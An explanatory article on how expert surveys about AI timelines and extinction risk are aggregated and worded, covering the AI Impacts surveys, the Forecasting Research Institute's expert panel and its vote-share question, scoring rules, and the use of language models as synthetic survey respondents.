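Adamczewski refitted the data with more flexible curves that pass through all three points, and the group's curve hardly changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and a ten-point error in one person's curve has little effect on an average of hundreds of curves. The bad fits misrepresent individuals, but they aren't a good reason to distrust the average.

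### From many curves to one year

Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities on everyone's curves at each future year, which gives a linear pool. The pooled probability that machines could do every task reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The pooled probability that every occupation could be automated reaches 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the same years.

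Adamczewski compared the mean with the median:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, every task | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, every occupation | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions merged | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The second row comes from a rerun of the original method, which gave 2110 instead of the published 2116. The last row merges the two questions and uses the flexible curves as well as replacing the mean with the median, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging method. Adamczewski did isolate that effect in a separate comparison for six milestones. Each time, the median curve started below the mean curve and later rose above it.

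Suppose three people are certain that an event will happen in 2030, 2060 and 2200 respectively. The mean of their probability curves rises to 33% in 2030, 67% in 2060 and 100% in 2200, while the median goes from 0% to 100% in 2060. A few people with high probabilities can raise the mean at early dates, and a few with low probabilities can lower it at late dates, without affecting the median. The mean curve is flatter because it includes the disagreement between people, most of which the median leaves out. So the steeper median curve is no evidence that the researchers are more certain than the mean curve suggests.

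Because the mean curve is so flat, small changes in the answers can also move the 50% date by many years. Between 2051 and 2110, the curve for occupations rises by only about half a percentage point a year, and after that it rises even more slowly. At half a point a year, adding five points to everyone's probabilities would bring the 50% date forward by a decade. The date moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey, a shift of 48 years, but the typical respondent's probability for any given year need not have changed much.

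The narrow band around the mean curve in the published charts is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. It is narrow because so many people answered, but a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Adamczewski's own chart shades the middle half of the curves instead. With tasks and occupations merged, the median probability of automation by 2048 is 20%, but a quarter of respondents are below 1% and another quarter are above 60%. For 2103, the median is 80% and the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski suggests summarising this as what "the median expert thinks", but admits that nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

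Averaging the years instead of the probabilities doesn't work here because some people answered "never". The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating every occupation is 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Three entries of 100 million years among about 390 people would be enough to explain that mean. In the linear pool, someone who says "never" adds a 0% to the average for each year, so it makes no difference whether the researchers enter 100 million years or a billion.

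The geometric mean of odds fails as well, because at almost any date some of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and many respondents gave those answers themselves. The result even depends on how computers store numbers, since they can record a probability extremely close to 0 but round one equally close to 1 up to exactly 1. Adamczewski tried replacing extreme values with milder ones and found that the geometric mean roughly matches the arithmetic mean if everything below about 10% counts as 10% and everything above about 90% as 90%. That rule suits this survey poorly, because the survey asked half its respondents for the dates at which they reach 10% and 90%.

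That leaves the mean of probabilities and the median. Adamczewski prefers the median, mainly because it gives the same curve whether it is applied to probabilities or to years, but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

### Two camps on the automation of work

The choice matters most for occupations. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the curves give very low probabilities and a few give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the curves form one big cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The mean for 2100 is a little under 50%, which falls between the two clusters, just as the average of the divided hundred did. By 2500 most curves are close to 100%, but enough are still low to keep the mean below 80% until 2843.

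Taken together, researchers give full automation of work a 50% chance by 2116, but few of their individual curves show someone who is unsure about the early twenty-second century. For tasks, Adamczewski found less extreme skew and no strong split at any date, so the 2047 figure is more likely to be near many researchers' views.

The two clusters are partly a product of the method, though. The latest date in the questions about occupations was 2073, 50 years ahead, so for people who gave probabilities, the values for 2080 and 2100 are extrapolations. The clusters also mix these people with those who gave dates, and the wording of the question strongly affects the answers.

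### How the wording moves the date

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation could still be beyond them. But in every round the date for occupations has been more than sixty years later:

| Year in which the mean curve reaches 50% | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

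Random subsets of respondents answered each question, so different beliefs in the two groups can't explain a gap this large. Grace and colleagues don't know what does, but suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have led people to give later dates. Some respondents may have pictured physical work only when they thought about occupations, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

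Readers mostly hear the earlier date, which is 2047 for tasks, rather than 2116 for occupations. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski therefore merged the two questions into one curve, so that if only one figure spreads, it at least draws on both sets of answers. The merged curve reaches 50% in 2073, which falls between the two dates but is not close to either.

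The published date of 2047 is a compromise of this kind. The mean curve for machines doing every task reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, among people who supplied dates, and after 34 years, in 2057, among those who supplied probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally because they don't know which wording of the question is more accurate.

The same effect appears in questions about a single job. When people named the year in which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople, about 85% named 2043 or earlier, which means they thought the chance would be at least 50% by then. When others gave a probability for 2043, the median was 50%. If wording made no difference, the median should have been well above 50%.

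### Does each respondent have a single date?

The wordings were assigned at random, so the two halves must have held much the same beliefs beforehand. Many people would therefore have answered differently if given the other wording. Because some of the spread between respondents comes from the questions, Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree.

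Nobody answered both ways, so we can't tell how far any one person's answer would have moved. Each round also approaches a new set of authors, so a change between rounds could come from different people answering or from people changing their minds. A better design follows the same people over time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that did this for part of its sample and drew the rest from a new sample of conference authors.

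Most respondents had probably not settled on a date before the survey. Only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than humans. The rest may have resembled people who first form an opinion on nuclear energy when an interviewer asks about it. Such a person's belief is better described as a range of years than as a single year, and the question's wording partly determines which part of the range they report.

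Still, the answers vary too consistently to be just noise. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the predicted dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier. In all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, people who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to master every task sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2023, their predicted date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's.

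Respondents also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. When 671 of them were asked how much their view of when machines would master every task differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and only 10% said "a lot". But among those who gave a probability of this happening within 20 years, 15% of the answers were 4% or lower and another 15% were 75% or higher.

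### The chance of extinction

The survey also asked for the probability of catastrophe. Each respondent received one of the first three questions in this table, and nearly everyone received the last:

| Question | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
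| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of machines that can do every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 9% | 5% | 38% |

For the first question, the mean is more than three times the median. At least half of the respondents gave 5% or less, but a quarter gave about 20% or more. Reporting that "researchers put the risk at 5%" or "at 16%" gives an accurate group statistic but leaves out most of the range.

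No one could coherently hold both of the estimates in the first two rows. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The gap between the means is bigger than chance would normally produce in samples this large, and the 2022 survey found a similar gap (20.5% against 15.7%). Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered the two questions, though, so no individual contradicted themselves.

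The last row is more informative, because it comes from almost the same people as the first three combined. Their average answer across the first three questions was about 17%, almost twice the 9% they gave to all "extremely bad" outcomes. If everyone had given that category at least as much probability as extinction or disempowerment, its mean would have been at least as high too. So some people must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than the category that should include it, unless they think that permanent disempowerment is not extremely bad, or expect it from AI that can't do every task. The gap may come from the format of the last question, which made people divide 100% among five outcomes and so may have left less for the worst one.

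The five medians for the last question show the weakness of medians on connected questions, which is that they need not add up to 100%. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports medians of 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which add up to only 75%. The medians in the 2019 survey also added up to 75%, with 2% for "extremely bad".

Headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers objected to the underlying survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He complained that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to do every task would exist, and doubted that most respondents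 were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gave a longer defence in October 2025. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of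 smarter-than-human machines, which is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the overall median.

It is weaker evidence that the 5% is a considered belief, since it comes from people who said they had hardly thought about the subject. Another reason for doubt is an earlier experiment, reported in 2023 by Karger and other researchers, in which college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who thinks the risk is tiny but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that many people gave much higher figures, which can't be attempts to express a tiny one, and that only one study has found such a large effect.

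AI Impacts concedes two of the critics' points. Experts' predictions are inconsistent across question wordings, and it isn't clear what respondents counted as an extremely bad outcome. Some wrote in risks other than extinction, so the probability they would give to everyone dying may be much lower than the published figures.

### How the forecasts have fared

The headline years of 2047 and 2116 are too far off to score, but some of the survey's narrower forecasts have already turned out much too late. In 2023, the mean curve for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, reached 50% after 27 years, in 2050. When the survey ran again in December 2024, with over 1,000 researchers, the median estimate for the same milestone was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced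 an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The 2023 respondents had also expected it to be 22 years before AI could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals.

Some respondents may still have been right. About 250 people answered each question of this kind in 2023, and a minority could have expected success within three years even though the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. Other milestones may also not arrive equally early. Mastering every task includes physical work such as wiring a new house, which respondents thought was 17 years away. Todd found that AI experts underestimated progress over the 18 months to October 2026, though by less than superforecasters and the public did. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

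More recent forecasts give much earlier dates, but most of them come from different people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analysed a survey in which half of the respondents expected machines to master every task by 2030. The question used the same definition as the AI Impacts survey, but its respondents had chosen to take part in an AI forecasting exercise, whereas AI Impacts sampled conference authors. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They are a small group of forecasters who work together, and replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than mastering every task. Even so, the 2023 respondents thought AI was 19 years away from being able to research and write even one high-quality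 machine learning paper.

The gap between 2047 and these newer dates therefore reflects three years of news, a change in who is answering and, for Lifland and colleagues, a different milestone. To isolate the effect of the news, researchers have to survey the same people again. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that members of one panel surveyed this way raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

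## An expert panel asked to predict its own vote

The panel whose members raised their expectations of AI's impact is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025 to survey the same people every month for at least three years. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public also took part.

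The institute pays the experts $2,000 a year and offers prizes for accurate forecasts, so it needs a rule for settling each question. Published figures can settle a question about electricity use or investment, but no official figure measures how fast AI has progressed. The institute decided to settle that question by a vote of the panel.

### The question and its correction

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like the scenarios that Karger and colleagues later gave to economists. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, no freelance programmer can outperform AI, and AI can write a novel worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. The institute then asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for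 what had happened, in a vote it plans to hold in December 2030.

The experts' mean answer for "rapid" was 23%. Their median was 20%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 30%. The mean was 14% among superforecasters and 26% among the public.

When the institute published these results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In a footnote, it described the same figure as the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. Neither description matched the question, which was about a percentage of people.

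Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that nobody can work out a probability from a predicted vote share alone. Westwood and colleagues found that readers of election forecasts also confuse vote shares with probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid".

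Bouchard had also pointed out that "best match" means only the closest of three descriptions. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, "slow" would still be the best match, even though the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher. One of the report's authors agreed that the results should have mentioned this.

### Probability, majority and expected share

A respondent might have any of three numbers in mind. One is the probability *q* that progress will really be rapid. Another is the probability that more than half of the panel will say it was. The third, which the institute asked for, is the expected share of the panel that will say so, averaged over the ways the next few years might go.

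Its scoring rule for answers of this kind is squared error, which rewards people for reporting the expected share. If a respondent predicts a share *s* and the actual share turns out to be *S*, the expected penalty is

E[(*s* − *S*)²] = (*s* − E[*S*])² + Var(*S*)

where E[*S*] is the respondent's expected share and Var(*S*) is the variance of the shares they consider possible. Nothing the respondent writes can change the variance, so the best answer is *s* = E[*S*].

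Now let *a* be the share that the respondent expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share expected to choose it if progress is not. Then

E[*S*] = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*

If the panel is sure to be unanimous and right, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the expected share equals *q*. The institute's original wording would then have been correct, provided everyone gave the answer the scoring rewards.

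The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), shows what happens with a less perfect panel. Suppose a respondent thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognise it, but if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%. (The post uses 49 and 13 people out of 57 for the two cases and prints an answer of 35%, but those figures give 37%.)

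This respondent should therefore answer 36%, although they are certain that the vote will not be 36%. It will be either 90% or 20%.

The table compares this respondent with three others who also give rapid progress a 23% chance. For simplicity, each is sure what the vote would be in either case:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Probability that most choose "rapid" | Expected share |
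|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 23% | 36% |
| 45% | 5% | 0% | 14% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30% |

The probability of a majority can also differ from *q* without being zero. If a respondent gives a 90% chance that most panelists will say "rapid" when progress is rapid, and a 20% chance when it isn't, the same arithmetic gives a 36% chance of a majority.

The expected share exceeds *q* by (1 − *q*)*b* − *q*(1 − *a*), which is the expected share of panelists who wrongly choose "rapid" minus the expected share who wrongly reject it. When rapid progress is unlikely, there are more chances for the first mistake than for the second. If 10% of the panel will be wrong whether or not progress is rapid, someone with a *q* of 23% should answer 28%. So if the experts followed the scoring rule, their 23% may well overstate how likely they thought rapid progress was.

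The vote about 2030 will probably be divided, because people already disagreed about the scenarios in 2025. According to the report's author who replied to Bouchard, some panelists thought AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Bouchard thought the same scenario described human-level general intelligence or something close to it.

The experts' mean answers were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate". These means could arise if every expert was certain that progress would be moderate but expected the panel to split in those proportions. They could also arise if every expert expected a unanimous and correct vote, and the probabilities they gave the three scenarios averaged to the same figures. The written explanations make both extremes unlikely, but the means alone can't rule them out.

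### What respondents thought they were answering

These calculations assume that people gave the answer the scoring rewards. Bouchard doubted they would, and gave the example of a volcano in Iceland. Suppose the institute asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will know whether it has, so the true figure will be close to 0% or 100%. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might answer 100%, and someone who thinks the chance is 49% might answer 0%.

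Under squared error, the two people would do better to answer 51% and 49% respectively. The first person's expected penalty is 0.49 for answering 100% and only about 0.25 for answering 51%. But if the penalty were the plain distance between the prediction and the result, answering 100% would be slightly better. The best answer therefore depends on the scoring rule, which few people taking a survey are likely to think about.

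Getting this right also reduces the error only slightly. In titotal's example, a respondent who answers 36% is typically off by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 32 if they ignore the panel and answer with their own probability of 23%.

titotal thinks that many respondents simply gave their own probability of rapid progress. The full question is three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what the respondent has to estimate. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it.

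The experts' written explanations suggest that they read the question in different ways. One expert quoted by Murphy and colleagues gave "a roughly ~35% chance of AGI" by the end of 2030, which is a forecast about the world rather than the vote. Another expected rapid progress in most areas except robotics, but thought that "public perception will remain divided regardless of actual capabilities". Someone with that view could consider rapid progress very likely and still predict a modest share of votes for it.

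The corrected wording accurately describes what the institute asked, but it can't fix this problem. If some people gave *q* and others gave an expected share, the mean of 23% mixes two quantities in unknown proportions.

It's also unclear whose votes they were predicting. According to the question, 40% of the panel's experts were computer scientists and 10% were economists, but among the 339 experts the shares are 22% and 20%. The institute has promised three years of surveys, and the vote will take place more than two years after they end. If the panel has changed a lot or no longer exists by then, the institute says it will recruit a new one with the composition given in the question.

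### The case for asking about the panel

The institute's main defence is that a vote allows the question to be scored. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and without a vote nobody could say whose probability had been better. Scoring also gives respondents a reason to think carefully and shows over time which groups forecast well.

Scored questions can be very informative. In 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. At least three quarters of the experts had central forecasts of 90% or lower. By Todd's count, models reached 94% in September 2026, which showed without a vote that the panel had expected too little progress.

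A vote about the general pace of progress is less informative because the panel that settles the question can also be wrong. If 60% of the panel choose "rapid" in 2030, someone who predicted 60% will score well whether progress was rapid or the panel overestimated it out of excitement. The score measures how well people predict expert opinion, which may be useful to know, but not how well they predict AI.

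Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave a second defence in an exchange that titotal quotes. He imagines a stubborn man called Bob who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. It is still useful to know what Bob thinks his peers will say, and asking him to predict the panel's vote separates that from his own view.

titotal replies that one number can't separate the two. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has a 50% chance and that the panel will recognise it. Someone else may have a quite different view of progress but think that the panelists will answer at random. Both would give the same answer.

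Rearranging the earlier formula shows how large the problem is. A respondent's probability of rapid progress is

*q* = (*s* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

so an answer of 23% implies different probabilities depending on what the respondent expects from the panel:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress is not rapid | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
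|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

Karger is right that Bob's answer can be useful, which justifies asking the question. But the more completely Bob sets his own view aside, the less his answer reveals about it, so the institute was wrong to report the answers as the experts' own probabilities.

A commenter on titotal's post suggested another defence, that people may be more honest about an embarrassing opinion when asked about others. An expert who fears sounding foolish might give a low probability of rapid progress but a higher estimate of how many colleagues will report it. This defence works only if people base their predictions of others on their own beliefs, whereas Karger's requires the opposite.

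Karger also objected that the mistake had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts this. The question was one of 18, but only a few of those concerned AI progress in general, and the institute cited this one twice when it announced the panel.

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute again asked the panel about its future opinions, this time requesting the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The answer is a probability because the question asks whether a majority will agree. The median expert said 80%, and the institute reported that most experts expect such AI before 2100. Treating the panel's verdict as the truth is less risky here than in the 2030 question, because a majority has decades to form.

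The experts' median year for agreement was 2050, but the institute had asked them to assume that the panel would eventually agree. Someone who held both median views would therefore give only a 40% chance (80% × 50%) of agreement by 2050. On the same assumption, the median expert gave a 75% chance of agreement by 2065, so that person's overall probability would pass 50% between 2050 and 2065.

The economists' forecasts need a similar qualification. Karger and colleagues asked which scenario a panel of experts would judge to be the best match. Unlike the 23%, the economists' mean of 14% for rapid progress is a probability, but strictly it is the probability that the panel would choose that scenario.

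### Asking for both answers

The simplest solution is to ask people for their own view as well as a prediction of the panel's vote. titotal proposes asking each person how likely slow, moderate and rapid progress are, then how likely each is to be the panel's most common answer. A further question would be what share of the panel would agree that progress had been rapid if the respondent judged that it had.

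The vote could settle the question about the most common answer. The last question is harder to score, because the institute would have to ask each respondent in 2030 whether they thought progress had been rapid. Nobody could score the personal probabilities, but they are what most readers want to know.

Other methods use predictions of other people's answers to reward honesty when nobody can check the truth. Murphy and colleagues cite several that the institute might use. One is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004. Each person chooses an answer and predicts what share of the group will choose each option. Part of their reward depends on how the actual share for their chosen answer compares with the predictions:

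information score = ln(actual share / geometric mean of predicted shares)

Suppose 30% of a panel says "rapid" and the geometric mean of the panel's predictions for that share is 20%. Everyone who said "rapid" scores ln(1.5), or about 0.41. If 50% say "moderate" and the geometric mean of the predictions is 60%, everyone who said "moderate" scores about −0.18. The other part of the score depends on how accurately each person predicted the shares.

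This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes that progress has been rapid usually expects more "rapid" votes than someone who disagrees. They therefore expect the group to underestimate the "rapid" vote, which gives "rapid" the best expected score for them. Prelec proved that honesty is each person's best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and people draw conclusions from their own opinions in the same rational way.

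The method recovers what people think, which may be wrong. Prelec and other researchers later used the same two responses to look for the truth, by choosing whichever answer is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of a group wrongly says that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and expects 90% to agree. The other 40% know it isn't, but also know the mistake is common, so they expect 75% to say it is. The average prediction is that 84% will say "yes" and 16% "no". In fact 40% say "no", far more than predicted, so the later method picks "no", the correct answer.

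The method works here because the minority knows something the majority doesn't. A conspiracy theory with more believers than most people realise would also be surprisingly popular. To trust the method on AI progress, we would need reason to think the people with the unexpectedly common view were better informed.

Two other methods on the institute's list use predictions differently. Choice matching, from 2019, bases part of each person's reward on how well the people who chose the same answer predicted the group's answers. Reciprocal scoring, from 2021, rewards people for predicting the forecasts of another group of skilled forecasters. Each person therefore gives only one number, which is meant to be both their own best forecast and their best prediction of the other group's forecasts. The two are the same only if people expect the other group to reach the same conclusion they did.

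The institute told respondents it would use some method of this kind to encourage honest votes in 2030. That would make the vote a better record of what the panel believes then, but it wouldn't show what respondents meant by their answers in 2025.

Asking one person several related questions also helps to test whether their views are consistent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth survey, in which forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance of such a catastrophe directly caused by AI. The institute can check that each person's second estimate isn't higher than their first, which AI Impacts couldn't do with its first two extinction questions.

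### Half uncertainty and half disagreement

Many of the institute's other questions asked for more than a single figure, which let experts express uncertainty. Across all such questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variance to each expert's own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between experts.

They asked each expert for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and fitted a curve to the three answers. They used a beta curve for quantities with a lower and an upper limit, such as percentages, and a gamma curve for quantities with only one limit, such as investment. They then took a weighted linear pool of the curves and split its variance using the formula from the two-dates example.

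The even split is an average across questions, and individual questions vary:

| Forecast | Within-person uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 65% | 35% |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 53% | 47% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2027 | 41% | 59% |
| AI-discovered share of new drug sales, 2040 | 48% | 52% |

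As the forecast date gets further away, disagreement among the experts matters more for work hours and less for drug sales, although their forecasts presumably become less certain in both cases.

These percentages depend on parts of the curves that nobody supplied. Half of each person's probability lies outside the 25th and 75th percentiles, and variance depends heavily on extreme values. A 5% chance of being 40 points from the mean adds 80 to the variance, while a 95% chance of being 5 points away adds only about 24. Karger and colleagues had better information about the extremes because they asked for 10th and 90th percentiles.

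For work hours in 2030, though, the original answers support the even split. The experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of hours, and the middle half of their central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The median of the experts' own 25th percentiles was 9%, and the median of their 75th percentiles was 28%. So a typical expert's range was about as wide as the range of opinion across the panel.

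The institute couldn't do the same for the scenario question, since each person gave only one predicted share per scenario. As Bouchard notes, someone who is 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and someone who is only 51% sure of it could both answer 30%.

### The same people nine months later

In the first survey, the institute also asked about AI's long-term impact, using a scale of technologies devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is an event on the scale of the rise of humans. Respondents gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040. The institute said in advance that it would not score this question because it was too subjective, so the answers are meant to be respondents' own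 probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. For each person, it calculated an expected level by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. Someone who gives 20% to Level 7, 50% to Level 8 and 30% to Level 9 has an expected level of 8.1.

The experts' mean rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' mean rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's rose by 0.07. A reader who saw only the experts' figure might think each expert had become slightly more impressed by AI.

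Of the participants who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than a point, 11% lowered it by more than a point and 74% stayed within a point of their earlier answer. The institute doesn't give these percentages for experts alone. If the large rises and falls were similar in size, they mostly cancelled out, and much of the increase in the mean must have come from smaller changes.

Some of the large changes may not reflect changes of mind. People who answer again after nine months can give different probabilities without having learned anything, and this inconsistency should produce about as many rises as falls. Because 11% gave lower forecasts, many of the 15% who gave higher ones might have done so by chance. But some people may have had good reasons to lower their forecasts, and only more rounds of the same question could distinguish them from people who were inconsistent.

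The level each expert considered most likely is more informative than the mean, because a panel split between Levels 7 and 9 could also have a mean of about 8. Among experts who answered both times, the share who considered Level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

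## Language models as survey respondents and forecasters

Asking people the same question again is a flawed test of whether they are clones, because they remember their answers or change their minds. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has neither problem if the researcher opens a new conversation each time, so it can answer one question a thousand times without any answer affecting the next. Researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents and as forecasters, usually averaging many answers.

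### Repeated runs as clones

A language model writes its answer one short piece of text at a time. At each step it gives every possible next piece a score, converts the scores into probabilities and picks a piece at random. If *z*ᵢ is the score of piece *i*, its probability is

exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / [exp(*z*₁/*T*) + exp(*z*₂/*T*) + …]

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose that only "yes" and "no" are possible, and that "yes" scores one point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model says "yes" 73% of the time. At 0.2 it does so 99.3% of the time, and as the temperature approaches 0 it always says "yes".

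Runs with the same model, prompt and temperature are almost identical respondents because they all use the same probabilities, although a company may alter its model between runs. If 730 of 1,000 runs return "yes", the model's probability of returning "yes" is close to 73%. This figure is not an estimate of how many people would say "yes", and it is a poor measure of the model's confidence because the researcher could have raised it to 99% by lowering the temperature.

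Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. After they subtracted each model's average error on each question within each batch of runs, the remaining errors were practically uncorrelated between runs, as expected for clones. But some batches used a different version of the prompt. When they subtracted only the model's average error on each question across all batches, the correlation between runs in the same batch reached 0.65 for one model. Runs of the same model may therefore not be clones if their prompts differ.

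Repeated runs of one language model can give almost identical answers. In an early experiment, reported in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1. They couldn't analyse six of the studies because nearly every run gave the same answer to a key question. In one, the answer on political identity was "conservative" in 99.6% of runs, and "liberal" in 99.3% when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Agreement among 99.6% of people would be an overwhelming consensus, but these runs all sampled from one set of probabilities, which a trivial change could reverse.

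Newer models still show much of this uniformity. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that models trained to follow instructions tend to settle on a single answer, more so than versions without this training. Yet when asked directly, the same models could describe how human answers vary. Asking once for the whole distribution gave an estimate with less than half the error of one built by combining answers from many simulated people.

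### A persona for each run

To get more variety, researchers give each run a persona, a description of the person whose answers the model should imitate. A model prompted this way is called a synthetic respondent. Runs with different personas can have different probabilities, so the share of "yes" answers becomes an average over the personas. Whether that average resembles the result of a survey of real people depends on whether the model answers like one person who fits the description or like the typical person who does.

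Suppose a population has two equally common profiles. A policy has the support of 60% of people with the first profile and 40% of those with the second. A second policy divides them in the same way, and within each profile people's views on the two policies are unrelated. A model that always gave the most common answer for the profile would produce these results:

| | Real people | Synthetic respondents |
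|---|---|---|
| Support for the first policy | 50% | 50% |
| Support among people with the first profile | 60% | 100% |
| Support among people with the second profile | 40% | 0% |
| Same answer on both policies | 52% | 100% |

The synthetic sample matches the overall figure exactly. But it widens the difference between the profiles from 20 points to 100, removes all disagreement within each profile, and makes two almost unrelated opinions perfectly correlated.

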